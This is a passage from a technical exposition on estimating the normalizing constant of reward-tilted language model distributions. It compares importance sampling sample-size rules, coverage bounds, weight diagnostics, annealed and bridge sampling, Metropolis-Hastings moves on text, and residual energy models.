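With many more than exp(KL) samples the estimate is close to Z on average, and with many fewer it is very probably too low.

The theorem requires the support condition and a finite KL divergence. It is useful only when R stays close to its mean, because otherwise the two probabilities on the right-hand side are large. In the normal example, R has mean s²/2 and standard deviation s. At s = 4 these are 8 and 4, so the threshold is about 55 samples at one standard deviation below the mean and about 160,000 at one above. The ratio of the standard deviation to the mean is 2/s, which shrinks as s grows but is still 20% at s = 10.

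Concentration is most plausible when the log ratio is a sum of many small, nearly independent terms. Chatterjee and Diaconis use coin flips as an example. Suppose the proposal flips 100 fair coins and the target flips 100 coins that each come up heads 70% of the time. The target is then the proposal tilted with the number of heads as the reward and λ = 0.85. The KL divergence is 8.2 nats, so exp(KL) is about 3,700, while one plus the chi-square divergence is 2.8 million. However, a response's tokens are not independent, and a reward that depends on the response as a whole may not behave like a sum.

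The pass-or-fail problem with p = 0.01 and λ = 5 shows how badly the rule can fail when R does not concentrate. The log ratio is 4.09 for a pass and −0.91 for a failure, and the target passes 60% of the time. The KL divergence is therefore 2.09 nats and exp(KL) is 8.1, so the rule gives about eight samples, but eight samples usually contain no pass. The average of R lies between two values that are 5 nats apart, so it describes neither kind of response. As λ grows, failures make up less of the target and exp(KL) rises to 1/p, which is 100. *Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) finds the same 1/p threshold for a plain hit-or-miss estimate of a small probability, where R does not vary and the threshold is exactly the expected number of samples needed for one hit.

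The theorem gives the right scale for N, but its explicit bounds are too loose to use directly for choosing a sample size, even in the normal case. At s = 4 and N = exp(16), or about 9 million, the first bound allows an average relative error of 0.93. Li and colleagues point out that the square root is unnecessary when estimating Z itself, which lowers the bound to 0.45. The true error is smaller still. Chatterjee and Diaconis say they did not try to find the best constants.

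### Why the variance asks for so many more

The variance of a weight depends on the average of w². In the normal example, responses near z standard deviations above the mean contribute to this average in proportion to exp(2sz − z²/2), which peaks at z = 2s. For s = 4, the peak is eight standard deviations above the mean, and the base model produces a response that high about once in 10¹⁵ draws. Such responses largely determine the variance but contribute only about 0.003% of Z.

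The standard deviation of Ẑ can therefore be very large even when nearly every estimate is good. With s = 4 and N = 100,000, it is more than nine times Z, but the average of log Ẑ is only about 0.2 nats too low. The approximation CV²/(2N) fails at such a small N, where it gives a bias of 44 nats.

Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, argues for this reason that a small mean squared error is sufficient for a good estimate but too strict a requirement. The KL divergence of N normalized weights from equal weights is at most ln N, and their chi-square divergence is at most N − 1, so a sample of size N cannot reproduce a divergence larger than these limits. He derives necessary sample sizes from these limits. For two normal distributions of equal width, where the distance between their means corresponds to s, his bounds with a tolerance of 0.1 are as follows.

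| s | Samples needed, from KL | Samples needed, from chi-square |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 47 |
| 2.5 | 14 | 350 |
| 3.5 | 217 | about 10,000 |

The larger counts are needed for the sample to also reproduce the average of the squared ratio, which the error bar for Ẑ is based on. Estimating Z alone takes fewer samples.

The last entry is too low. Sanz-Alonso estimated the chi-square divergences from 10⁸ draws, and for s = 3.5 the exact formula leads to about 170,000 instead of 10,000. The estimate was probably low because squaring the weights doubles s from 3.5 to 7. The threshold for estimating the average of the squared weights is then exp(24.5), or more than 4 × 10¹⁰ draws, so 10⁸ draws missed most of that average.

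The variance can be infinite even when Z is easy to define. Suppose λr is never negative and exceeds x with probability exp(−1.5x). The average weight is then 3 and the KL divergence is only 0.9 nats, but the average squared weight is infinite. Li and colleagues give a similar case in which the proposal is a normal distribution narrower than the target. In such problems, the variance cannot give a sample count. If the reward is bounded and the base model is the proposal, the variance is finite, but it can still be far too large to be informative. *Optimality in importance sampling* (Llorente and Martino, 2026), a long survey of how to choose proposals, still uses minimum variance as its central criterion, partly because it is mathematically convenient.

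### Counting by coverage

A single divergence, whether KL or chi-square, compresses the whole distribution of the ratio into one number. Block and Shetty, whose paper appeared at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, use the distribution itself. The coverage at level M is the probability, under the target, that the ratio of target to proposal probability is at least M:

Cov(M) = P(ratio ≥ M), for a response from the target

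Small coverage is good, despite the name, because little of the target then lies where the proposal almost never samples. In the normal example, the log ratio has mean s²/2 and standard deviation s, so coverage at M = exp(KL) is exactly one half. If drawn, a response whose ratio exceeds N would by itself add more than Z to the average, so a typical sample of size N contains no such response. A typical run with exp(KL) samples therefore misses about half of Z, which agrees with the shortfall of ln 2 that Palassini and Ritort found.

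The integrated coverage ICov(M) is the area under the coverage curve from 0 to M, so ICov(M)/M is the curve's average height. Block and Shetty prove that if M is large enough that this average is at most ε, about M/ε samples are enough to estimate Z to within a factor of 1 ± ε. They also construct problems in which no estimator can improve on this number by more than a constant factor. Their estimator divides the samples into groups, averages the weights in each group and takes the median of the averages, which makes a large error very unlikely with few extra samples. The ordinary average has a similar guarantee, but the number of samples it needs grows faster as the allowed chance of failure shrinks.

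When the chi-square divergence is finite, the area under the curve never exceeds one plus that divergence, and the M/ε rule reduces to the familiar count of about chi-square/ε². It can be much smaller than this when a few extreme ratios inflate the variance. For s = 4 and ε = 0.1, leaving out constant factors, the counts are:

| Task | Rule | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Draw approximately from the target | M ln(1/ε), with Cov(M) = ε | 1.2 million |
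| Avoid underestimating Z by more than 10% | M/ε, with Cov(M) = ε | 5 million |
| Estimate Z to within 10% either way | M/ε, with ICov(M)/M = ε | 16 million |
| Estimate Z to within 10%, by the variance | Chi-square/ε² | 890 million |

All of these sample counts are far above exp(KL) = 3,000, which is enough only to get the estimate within a factor of about two. Getting within 10% takes many more samples because the log ratio varies so widely.

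The one-sided estimate in the second row, which needs fewer samples, is a high quantile of the individual weights instead of their average. It is at least (1 − ε)Z with high probability, but the only guaranteed upper bound is M times Z. Here M is about 500,000, so the estimate could be 13 nats too high. This might suit someone who only needs to avoid underestimates, but it is a weak basis for a training target. The reduction in samples compared with two-sided estimation is greatest when the ratio has light tails, because a two-sided estimate always needs at least about 1/ε² samples.

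Block and Shetty also ask what one can conclude from a divergence alone, without knowing the coverage curve. They consider the f-divergences, each of which averages some convex function f of the ratio under the proposal. The answer depends on how fast f grows:

- If f grows only linearly, as for total variation distance, there are problems for which no finite sample suffices. Such a divergence can stay small even when the proposal misses part of the target entirely.
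- If f grows faster than linearly but no faster than quadratically, the bound depends on the divergence. It is about chi-square/ε² for the chi-square divergence and exp(c × KL/ε)/ε for the KL divergence, where c is a constant.
- If f grows faster than quadratically, about 1/ε² samples are enough once ε is small, and no divergence can improve on this.

Block and Shetty's bound for KL is far larger than exp(KL) because they do not assume that the log ratio concentrates. A target could put a fraction ε of its probability on responses with a log ratio of KL/ε. Those responses would account for the whole KL divergence, and finding them would take about exp(KL/ε) samples. Someone who knew only that KL is 8 nats and wanted 10% accuracy would have to allow for exp(80) samples or more, although the normal example needs about 16 million.

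The first row of the table shows another of their results, that approximate sampling is easier than estimating Z. Sampling only requires the draws to include responses typical of the target, which depends on the coverage at a single level M. Estimating Z also requires knowing how common those responses are, which depends on the rest of the curve. If the ratio has a fixed upper bound, the number of samples needed for a distribution within ε of the target grows only as ln(1/ε), compared with 1/ε² for estimating Z. In many classical counting problems, the two tasks are about equally hard. For a language model, the result means that picking one response from a weighted batch can work reasonably well even when the same batch gives a poor estimate of log Z.

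### What the sample can reveal about itself

The sampled weights are a poor substitute for knowledge of the target because they limit how large the estimated divergence and standard error can be. The effective sample size is never below 1, so the chi-square divergence inferred from it is at most N − 1. With eight samples, the estimated divergence is therefore at most 7, while the true value at s = 4 is 9 million. The observed standard error can never exceed Ẑ, and it equals Ẑ only when a single weight makes up the whole sum. The usual error bar for log Ẑ is the standard error divided by Ẑ, so it never extends more than 1 nat either side. With s = 4 and eight samples, log Ẑ is 4.1 nats too low on average.

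Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a stronger statement about the observed variance, measured in units where Z is 1. Suppose one stops sampling when the observed variance falls below a fixed tolerance. Then there is a sample size, depending only on the tolerance, at which this criterion will very probably be met, however far apart the target and proposal are. For a tolerance of 0.1, their upper limit on this sample size is 2 × 10³⁰³, so the theorem matters only in principle. The coin-flip example shows the problem at practical sample sizes. The observed standard deviation stayed fairly small at every sample size up to a million, even where the estimate was badly wrong, because when all the weights drawn so far are tiny compared with Z, their variance is tiny too.

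In practice people divide by the estimate, as the effective sample size does, and Chatterjee and Diaconis have no proof that such relative measures fail in the same way. In the normal example, these measures do give some warning. With s = 4 and eight samples, the largest weight usually makes up most of the sum, so the effective sample size is close to 1. But it looks good when the weights drawn so far happen to be similar. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (Mousavi and Elvira, 2026) points out that when a method uses several proposals at once, a high effective sample size shows only that the sum isn't dominated by a few weights, and the proposals may all be exploring the same region.

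As an alternative, Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest the largest weight divided by the sum of all the weights, averaged over repeated samples of the same size. They would accept a sample size once this average falls below a threshold such as 0.01. The reasoning is the same as in the derivation of the shortfall. The largest draw dominates the sum when there are fewer than exp(KL) samples, and the share of any one draw shrinks above that number. In the coin-flip example, this statistic correctly showed that small samples were inadequate. It also gave sensible results on a problem of Donald Knuth's, counting paths across a 10 × 10 grid that never cross themselves, where it was above 0.2 with 1,000 samples and tiny with 100,000.

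Averaging the statistic requires many repeated samples, and a threshold of 0.01 can be very strict. In the normal example with s = 4, the statistic would fall to 0.01 only after billions of draws, long after the estimate had become accurate. The statistic can also miss a problem completely. Chatterjee and Diaconis construct a case where the proposal gives a large number of outcomes equal probability, but the target puts half of its probability on one of them. Until that outcome is drawn, all weights are equal and the largest share is 1/N.

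A more common check, used in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015), fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest weights. The fitted shape parameter k̂ measures how heavy the tail is. As *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018) explains, a distribution with shape k has finite moments up to order 1/k, so the variance is finite if k is below 1/2. Simulations in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* show useful convergence for k̂ up to about 0.7 and unreliable estimates above that. The exponential-tailed reward described earlier has k = 2/3, so it would narrowly pass even though its variance is infinite.

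*To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025) gives a threshold that also depends on the sample size, the smaller of 0.7 and 1 − 1/log₁₀ N. With 100 samples, the threshold is 0.5. With eight, the number that A*-PO and DISA draw per prompt, it is below zero, so any sign of an unbounded tail disqualifies the estimate. Eight weights are in any case too few to fit a tail reliably.

With larger samples, k̂ may overstate how unreliable the estimate is. A normal score has finite moments of every order, so the true shape parameter is 0. But the fit uses only the part of the tail that the sample reaches, and for s = 4 this gives a k̂ above 1 even with 100,000 samples, although the estimate is then only about 0.2 nats too low. *To MCMC or not to MCMC* notes that a large k̂ does not necessarily make an approximation useless.

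A low k̂ is more dangerous than a high one, because the fit cannot detect a separate group of responses beyond the observed tail. Suppose λr is normal with m = 0 and s = 1, except that one response in 10,000 takes an unusual approach and scores 15 higher. These responses contribute almost all of Z and raise log Z from 0.5 to 6.3. A sample of 3,000 misses them in 74% of runs. In those runs, the effective sample size is about 1,100, the largest weight is less than 1% of the total, and k̂ is around 0.3. All three checks pass, although the estimate of log Z is 5.8 nats too low.

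## Raising the reward weight in steps: annealed importance sampling and bridge sampling

Annealing methods move from the base model to the target by raising the reward weight in small steps, which can avoid the exponential growth in the number of samples needed. Let π_t denote the tilted distribution at reward weight t and Z(t) its partition function, so π_0 is the base model and π_λ is the target. The methods estimate how much Z grows from each weight to the next.

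### The slope of log Z

Differentiating log Z(t) with respect to t gives

d log Z(t)/dt = Σ_y π₀(y|x) r(x, y) exp(t r(x, y)) / Z(t) = average reward under π_t

Since log Z is zero at t = 0, log Z(λ) is the area under the curve of average reward from t = 0 to t = λ. Thermodynamic integration estimates this area by sampling from π_t at several values of t, averaging the rewards at each one, and integrating the averages numerically, for example with the trapezoid rule.

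The slope of the curve is the variance of the reward under π_t, so the average reward never falls as t rises. If we cut the area under the curve into strips and replace each strip with a rectangle, the rectangles' total area is at most log Z when we use the curve's height at each strip's left edge, and at least log Z when we use its height at the right edge. With a single strip, the lower bound is λ times the base model's mean reward, which is the quantity Kimi uses, and the upper bound is λ times the target's mean reward.

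If rewards are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average reward at weight t is t, so the area for λ = 5 (the case s = 5) is 12.5 nats. With five strips of width 1, the left rectangles add up to 10 and the right ones to 15, while the trapezoid rule is exact because the curve is a straight line. In the pass-or-fail problem with p = 0.01 and λ = 5, the curve bends upward from 0.01 to 0.60, and the trapezoid rule with five strips gives 0.925 instead of 0.906.

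### One jump or five steps

We can also estimate the growth of Z directly. Choose weights 0 = t₀ < t₁ < … < t_K = λ. For neighbouring weights,

Z(t_k)/Z(t_{k−1}) = average under π_{t_{k−1}} of exp((t_k − t_{k−1}) r)

and the product of all K ratios is Z(λ). Each ratio is an ordinary importance sampling problem in which the proposal is the previous distribution on the path.

For s = 5, a single jump spans a KL divergence of 12.5 nats, while each of five equal steps spans 0.5 nats. The chi-square divergence is 7 × 10¹⁰ for the jump and 1.7 for each step. The logarithms of the five ratios are 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, which add up to 12.5. With 200 independent samples at each step, the estimate of log Z has a standard deviation of about 0.2 nats and is about 0.02 nats too low on average. Drawing all 1,000 samples from the base model instead gives an estimate that is 2.5 nats too low.

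This gain depends on having good samples at every step, but the base model supplies them only at t = 0. If the samples at a later weight come from the wrong distribution, the ratio estimated from them will be wrong, and drawing more samples the same way won't correct it.

### Annealed importance sampling

Neal (1998), in *Annealed Importance Sampling*, showed how to keep the estimate of Z unbiased even when the samples along the path are poor. The method uses Markov transitions, which are random changes to the current response. The transition at weight t_k must leave π_{t_k} invariant, meaning that a response drawn from π_{t_k} still has that distribution after the change. One run goes as follows:

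1. Draw a response y₀ from the base model and set w = 1.
2. Multiply w by exp((t₁ − t₀) r(y₀)).
3. Apply a transition that leaves π_{t₁} invariant, which turns y₀ into y₁.
4. Repeat both operations for t₂, t₃ and so on, and stop after the multiplication for t_K.

The logarithm of the final weight is

log w = Σ_k (t_k − t_{k−1}) r(y_{k−1})

and the estimate Ẑ is the average of w over N independent runs. The base model's probabilities do not appear in the weight, because they are the same at every reward weight and cancel.

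To see why Ẑ is unbiased, treat the whole sequence y₀, …, y_{K−1} as a single sample. The procedure above gives each sequence some probability, F. Now imagine running it backward, starting with an exact target sample for y_{K−1} and applying the reversed transitions down to y₀. This gives the same sequence a probability B. When we write out the ratio B/F, invariance lets us replace each reversed transition by the forward one times a ratio of probabilities under π_{t_k}. The transition probabilities then cancel, leaving

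B/F = w/Z

The average of B/F over forward runs is 1, so the average of w is Z. This holds even if the transitions don't come close to their invariant distributions. The argument is the importance sampling identity applied to sequences of responses instead of single responses.

Jensen's and Markov's inequalities therefore apply as before, and log Ẑ is still too low on average and rarely much too high. For a single run,

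average of log w = log Z − KL(F ‖ B)

so the bias is the KL divergence from the forward to the backward process. As Grosse and colleagues point out, this is at least as large as the divergence from the distribution of the run's final response to the target. A small bias therefore also means that the run produces good approximate target samples.

If the transitions do nothing, every reward in the sum is r(y₀), and the method reduces to the base-model estimate. If each transition instead produces a fresh, independent sample from its distribution, the average of log w equals the sum of the left rectangles. Guo, Tao and Chen (2025), in *Complexity Analysis of Normalizing Constant Estimation*, describe thermodynamic integration as annealed importance sampling with perfect transitions. For the normal example with s = 5, perfect transitions would give:

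| Steps | KL per step (nats) | Average log w for one run | 1 + chi-square for whole runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 0 | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| 5 | 0.5 | 10 | 148 |
| 25 | 0.02 | 12 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 12.4 | 1.3 |

Five steps are worse here than in the previous calculation because each run multiplies weights from single draws before any averaging. Neal finds the best balance between the length and number of runs. The number of responses needed for a given accuracy is proportional to K exp(s²/K), which is lowest at K = s², or 25 steps. Forty runs of 25 steps use 1,000 responses and give a standard deviation of about 0.2 nats, the same as five steps with 200 samples each.

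If the log ratio is a sum over many independent components, the best number of steps grows in proportion to the number of components, while the computation needed for a single jump grows exponentially. Neal presents this as a rough guide to how the method scales, since in practice transitions are imperfect and components are not independent.

In his first experiment, the target is a narrow normal distribution in six dimensions and the starting distribution is a wide one. The true normalizing constant is known to be 0.000248. With 200 distributions on the path and 1,000 runs, he estimated it as 0.000236, with a standard error of 0.000008. The relative variance of the weights was 1.12. He then tried two ways of halving the computing time. Halving the updates at each step raised the variance to 2.18, and halving the number of steps raised it to 2.72, so it was better to spread the same number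 of updates over more steps.

### Bridge sampling

All the estimates so far move upward from the base model. Bridge sampling also uses samples from the upper end. Let q be a proposal and w the usual importance weight. For almost any function h of the response,

Z = (average of w h under q) / (average of h under π⋆)

because the numerator is the sum of π₀ exp(λr) h over all responses, which is Z times the denominator. Setting h = 1 gives ordinary importance sampling. Setting h = 1/w gives the harmonic mean estimate, which uses only target samples.

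Bennett introduced the idea in physics in 1976. Twenty years later, Meng and Wong, in *Simulating Ratios of Normalizing Constants via a Simple Identity*, developed the general theory and found the function h with the smallest variance for large independent samples. If a fraction a of all the samples comes from the target and the rest from the proposal, it is

h = 1 / (a w + (1 − a) Z)

This contains the unknown Z, so one starts with a guess, computes the estimate, puts it back into h and repeats until the estimate stops changing. The responses and their weights stay the same, so the iterations need no further calls to the language model.

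With equal numbers of samples from both ends, the final value satisfies

Σ over proposal samples of w/(w + Ẑ) = Σ over target samples of Ẑ/(w + Ẑ)

If we mixed the two sets of responses together, w/(w + Z) would be the probability that a response came from the target. Bridge sampling therefore chooses Ẑ so that the expected number of base-model responses mistaken for target responses equals the expected number of target responses mistaken for base-model ones. Every term lies between 0 and 1, so a single very large weight cannot dominate the estimate as it can in an ordinary average.

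Consider p = 0.01 and λ = 5 again, with eight base-model responses and eight exact target samples. Target samples pass 60% of the time. Suppose all eight base-model responses fail and five of the target samples pass. Solving the equation gives log Ẑ = 0.94, close to the true 0.906, even though none of the base-model responses pass. The estimate is close because of the three failures among the target samples. Failures make up nearly all of the base model's responses but only a fraction 0.99/Z of the target's, so three failures in eight target samples suggest that Z is about 8/3.

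This estimate is 0.09 nats too high on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. Eight base-model responses alone give an estimate that is 0.67 nats too low on average. The comparison leaves out the compute needed to draw the target samples. In general, a bridge estimate can err in either direction.

How well the method works depends on how much the two distributions overlap. Guédon, Baey and Kuhn (2024), in *Estimation of ratios of normalizing constants using stochastic approximation*, give the variance of the optimal estimate, which for K samples from each end amounts to

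relative variance of Ẑ ≈ (2/K)(1/O − 1), where O = Σ_y 2 q π⋆/(q + π⋆)

The overlap O is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no outcomes in common, in which case the variance is infinite. For the normal example with s = 5, O is only 0.019, but 500 samples from each end would still give an error of roughly half a nat, because both sets contain a few responses from the region in between.

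As in ordinary importance sampling, the usual standard error estimate can be far too small here. Micaletto and Vehtari (2025) show that the estimated standard error of log Ẑ cannot exceed about 1.05, however bad the estimate of log Ẑ is. For one statistical model of voting, the estimated standard error was about 1.0 nats, while repeated runs differed by about 4.8 nats. They recommend trusting the estimated standard error only when it is below 0.3.

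Bridge sampling also works well with intermediate steps. *Simulating Normalizing Constants* (Gelman and Meng, 1998) describes thermodynamic integration as the limit of infinitely many connected bridges. *Estimating Ratios of Normalizing Constants Using Linked Importance Sampling* (Neal, 2005) builds bridge-like estimates into an annealed run. For the same computing time, this method was much more accurate than annealed importance sampling on some problems and about as accurate on others.

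### Using the policy's responses as well

Someone training a model has responses from both the base model and the policy, but using the policy's responses as the target samples in bridge sampling can bias the estimate, because the denominator is then an average under the policy rather than the target. If the policy passes 50% of the time in the example, instead of the target's 60%, the bridge estimate of log Z converges to 0.69 instead of 0.91.

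It is safer to treat the two sets as one sample from a mixture. With equal numbers from each model, every response gets the weight

w = π₀ exp(λr) / (½π₀ + ½π) = 2 exp(λr) / (1 + π/π₀)

whichever model wrote it. The average weight is an unbiased estimate of Z. No weight is more than twice what it would be with either model as the sole proposal.

Suppose the policy passes half the time and otherwise writes the same kinds of passing and failing responses as the base model. If we draw eight responses from each model, a pass has a weight of 5.8 and a failure 1.3, compared with 148 and 1 for the base model alone. The estimate then has a standard deviation of about 16% of Z. Sampling from the policy alone would reduce it further, because the weights would be nearly equal, at 3.0 for a pass and 2.0 for a failure.

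The base-model samples matter when the policy has stopped producing some kind of response. Suppose it no longer writes one of two equally common kinds of correct answer. An estimate from the policy alone then converges to a value 0.36 nats too low. The mixture estimate converges to the right value, but eight base-model responses include the missing kind only about 4% of the time, so small samples will still usually give an underestimate.

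### Upper bounds from reversed chains

With an exact target sample, we can also run the backward process from the proof above. The process starts at that sample with u = 1. Each step multiplies u by exp(−(t_k − t_{k−1}) r) for the current response, then applies a transition that leaves π_{t_{k−1}} invariant, until the reward weight reaches zero. The expected value of u is 1/Z.

The logarithm of an unbiased estimate of 1/Z is too low on average, so its negative overestimates log Z on average. By Markov's inequality, this negative logarithm falls more than b nats below log Z with probability at most exp(−b). Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015), in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*, combine it with the forward estimate to bracket log Z. If the two estimates agree to within a nat, they are very unlikely to be wrong by more than a few nats.

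With perfect transitions, the estimate from a single reversed run averages to the sum of the right rectangles. For s = 5, the forward and reversed estimates average 0 and 25 nats with one step, 10 and 15 with five steps, and 12 and 13 with 25 steps. The one-step reversed estimate is the harmonic mean estimate, and its large error explains that method's poor reputation.

The gap also measures the quality of the samples. Grosse and colleagues (2016) proved that the expected gap is at least the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the annealed samples and the target. A small expected gap therefore rules out a large divergence in either direction, including one caused by samples that miss whole groups of responses.

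The upper bound requires an exact sample from the target, which is hard to get. In Bayesian statistics, one can draw parameters from the prior and simulate data from them, and those parameters are an exact posterior sample for the simulated data. But in 2015, Grosse and colleagues knew of no way to get accurate upper bounds for real data. With an approximate sample, the supposed upper bound can be too low if the sampler has missed an important group of responses. For the same reason, a trained policy's responses do not provide a valid upper bound.

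When the reward is bounded and passes are not too rare, rejection sampling is a simple way to draw exact samples from the target. With rewards of 0 and 1, we draw responses from the base model, keep every pass, and keep each failure with probability exp(−λ). For a pass rate of p = 0.01 and λ = 5, each target sample takes about 60 base-model responses on average, and this average never exceeds 1/p.

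With eight such samples, the one-step reversed estimate averages 1.05 nats, a good upper estimate of log Z, which is 0.906. At λ = 10 the method breaks down because samples from the target fail only 0.4% of the time. In 96% of runs all eight samples pass and the estimate is 10 nats, although log Z is 5.4. Intermediate steps are then needed to lower the upper estimate.

### Moves on whole responses

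Applying any of this to text requires a transition that leaves a tilted language model invariant. The Metropolis-Hastings rule can turn almost any way of proposing changes into one. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, use it to sample reward-tilted responses. Given a current response y and a proposed response y′, it accepts y′ with probability

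min(1, [π_t(y′) × probability of proposing y from y′] / [π_t(y) × probability of proposing y′ from y])

and otherwise keeps y. The partition function cancels in this ratio, so nobody needs to know it.

A natural proposal for text is to cut the response at some position, keep everything before the cut and let the base model write a new ending. The base model's probability of the new ending then appears in both the numerator and the denominator, as does that of the old one. After cancelling these and the shared beginning, the acceptance probability is

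min(1, exp(t (r(y′) − r(y))))

so a better response always wins and a worse one sometimes does. Two details can spoil the cancellation. If the cut is equally likely to fall on any token of the current response, the ratio needs an extra factor of the old length divided by the new one. The base model must also write the ending with its own probabilities, without truncating unlikely tokens.

Each move requires evaluating the reward once and, if the cut is chosen uniformly, generating about half a response. Forty runs of 25 steps with ten moves per step would take about 10,000 reward evaluations and as much text as 5,000 full responses. That is far below the 270,000 samples suggested by exp(KL) for s = 5. But the moves within a run must happen one after another, and ten moves per step may be far too few.

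To see the problem in the acceptance rate, suppose a response has ten paragraphs and its reward is the sum of ten independent normal scores and has a standard deviation of 1. If the current response comes from π_t, the average acceptance rates are as follows.

| Paragraphs rewritten | t = 1 | t = 3 | t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last one | 82% | 50% | 26% |
| Last two | 75% | 34% | 11% |
| Last five | 62% | 13% | 1.2% |
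| All ten | 48% | 3.4% | 0.04% |

The ending stays easy to change, but changing the first paragraph means rewriting all ten, which succeeds only once in about 2,500 attempts at t = 5. So in a run with a modest number of moves, the opening almost stops changing well before the reward weight reaches its final value. The estimate of Z remains unbiased, but the importance weights vary more than in the table for perfect transitions.

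One could instead rewrite a passage in the middle and keep the text after it. The acceptance ratio then gains a factor: the probability of the later text given the new passage, divided by its probability given the old one. Computing this factor takes only one pass through the model and no further generation. However, later sentences often depend on earlier ones, so even a small edit can make the later text much less probable.

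### Abrupt changes along the path

Small steps in the reward weight help only if the transitions can move samples to follow the changing distribution. In the earlier example, λr is normal with s = 1, except that one response in 10,000 takes an unusual approach and scores 15 higher. These responses make up 4% of the tilted distribution at 40% of the full reward weight and 94% at 80%, so most runs would have to switch to the unusual approach between those two weights.

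If the moves only make small edits within the existing approach, no run will switch from the ordinary approach to the unusual one. Runs that started with an ordinary response then give an estimate of about 0.5 nats instead of the true 6.3, and adding more steps doesn't change this. If the moves rewrite the whole response, the base model proposes the unusual approach once in 10,000 attempts. A hundred runs would need about a million proposals for most of them to switch, while 100,000 plain base-model samples would contain about ten unusual responses.

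Neal demonstrated the same failure with a mixture of two narrow normal distributions. One had two thirds of the probability but was so narrow that it had almost no influence until the end of the path. Only 27 of 1,000 runs ended in this narrower component. Their weights were much larger than those of the other runs, so the estimate was still good, at 0.000766 for a true value of 0.000744. But doubling or quadrupling the number of steps hardly improved the accuracy. With only 100 runs, there would be about a 7% chance that none ended in the narrower component. Neal simulated this outcome and got an estimate of 0.000228 with a standard error of 0.000020. This estimate is 1.2 nats too low, and the small standard error would hide the mistake.

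A pass-or-fail reward has a similar transition. Tilting changes the pass rate but not the relative probabilities within the passing and failing groups. The KL divergence between two points on the path therefore equals that between two Bernoulli distributions with the same pass rates, which Tan and Hong use to analyse training with such rewards. For p = 0.01, the pass rate rises from 10% at t = 2.4 to 90% at t = 6.8. A path to λ = 1,000 in 100 equal steps would skip this whole region in its first step. Neal recommends spacing the weights so that each step adds about the same amount to the variance of log w, which here means placing most of them below t = 10.

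Even with well-spaced reward weights, the runs still have to reach passing responses. Rewriting the whole response produces a passing one with probability p, so each failing run needs about 1/p attempts, and annealing takes more compute than plain sampling. Rewriting only the ending can take fewer attempts if failed solutions often begin well, because the chance of passing from a good beginning may be much higher than p.

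Annealed importance sampling can handle some systems with sharp transitions. *Characterization of Phase Transitions with the Annealed Importance Sampling Algorithm* (Prat Pou, Romero and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the Ising model, a grid of interacting magnetic spins. With 4,096 steps and 4,096 runs, the method estimated the critical temperature of the two-dimensional model at 2.267, compared with the exact value of 2.269. Its estimates at low temperatures were also more accurate than those of two standard Markov chain methods. In this model, the spins' overall alignment grows continuously as the temperature falls below the critical value, so the runs don't have to find a distant group of states all at once.

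For continuous variables, Guo and colleagues bound the computation annealing needs in terms of how far probability has to move along the path. They show that this distance can be very large for the usual path, which corresponds to raising the reward weight, because probability may vanish in one region and reappear in a distant one. Their alternative path uses diffusion models and doesn't apply directly to text.

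Grosse and colleagues also tested nested sampling, which raises a score threshold instead of the reward weight. The share of the starting distribution above the threshold shrinks at a controlled rate, which avoids the sudden transition, but the method still needs good samples above each threshold. In their experiments, its estimates were too high too often to serve as stochastic lower bounds.

No choice of steps or moves can work efficiently for every reward, under standard assumptions in complexity theory. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, prove this with a base distribution uniform over strings of +1s and −1s. Their reward favours strings that split a given list of integers into two groups with equal sums. Finding such a split is a well-known hard problem. Their result concerns diffusion models, but a language model could produce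 the same random strings just as easily. The proof relies on integers that may be exponentially large, which makes the rewards very large too.

Zhu and Lu prove that, for step-by-step reasoning, the worst-case computation needed to sample from the target grows exponentially with the number of reasoning steps if the sampler gets no guidance before the end of a response. This lower bound applies to annealing over reward weights, which scores only complete responses. They also show that guided proposals with a Metropolis-Hastings correction take only polynomial time when partial responses can be scored accurately enough. The score's error at each step must shrink in proportion to one over the number of steps. Such a score also makes it possible to step through the tokens of a response instead of through reward weights.

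## Residual energy models of text: upper and lower estimates from base-model samples

Language modelers already faced an intractable partition function in the 1990s. From 1997, Ronald Rosenfeld and colleagues developed whole-sentence maximum entropy models, which multiply a simple model's probability for a sentence by the exponential of a weighted sum of features and then divide by Z. A feature can be any computable property of the sentence, and Zhu, Chen and Rosenfeld tried features based on grammatical structure in *Linguistic features for whole sentence maximum entropy language models* (1999). These models need one normalizing constant instead of one per context, but *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* points out that training them is complicated and in practice requires sampling.

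*Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*, by Yuntian Deng and colleagues, uses the same form with neural networks. The base model is a transformer, and a second network reads the whole text and outputs one number, the energy E:

P(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(−E(x, y)) / Z(x)

This is the target distribution with λr = −E. The energy is called "residual" because it only needs to correct the base model's errors.

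Deng and colleagues train the energy network to distinguish human text from base-model text, so −E acts as the log odds that a text is human. For a perfect classifier, exp(−E) would equal the ratio of a text's true probability to its probability under the base model, and Z would be exactly 1. Training is not guaranteed to produce a perfect classifier, so they still have to estimate Z.

### Why perplexity needs log Z

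The standard test of a language model is its perplexity on human text. This is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, and lower is better. For a continuation of T tokens,

log perplexity = −(1/T) [log π₀(y|x) − E(x, y) − log Z(x)]

If the estimate of log Z is too low, every continuation looks more probable than it is and the perplexity comes out too low. The log-mean estimate is too low on average, so it favors the residual model in any comparison with an ordinary language model, whose probabilities are exact. With T = 40, an error of 1 nat in log Z changes the perplexity by 2.5%.

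*Contrastive Entropy* (2016) avoids the problem by measuring how well a model distinguishes real test text from a distorted copy, a comparison in which Z cancels. But the result is not comparable with published perplexities. Deng and colleagues wanted a comparable number, so they looked for an estimate of log Z that errs in the other direction.

### An estimate from above

Let T_n be the log-mean estimate from n base-model samples. For large n its average is log Z − c/n, where c is half the chi-square divergence, plus terms that shrink faster. Suppose we combine T_n and T_{n−1} as follows:

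U_n = (2n − 1) T_n − 2(n − 1) T_{n−1}

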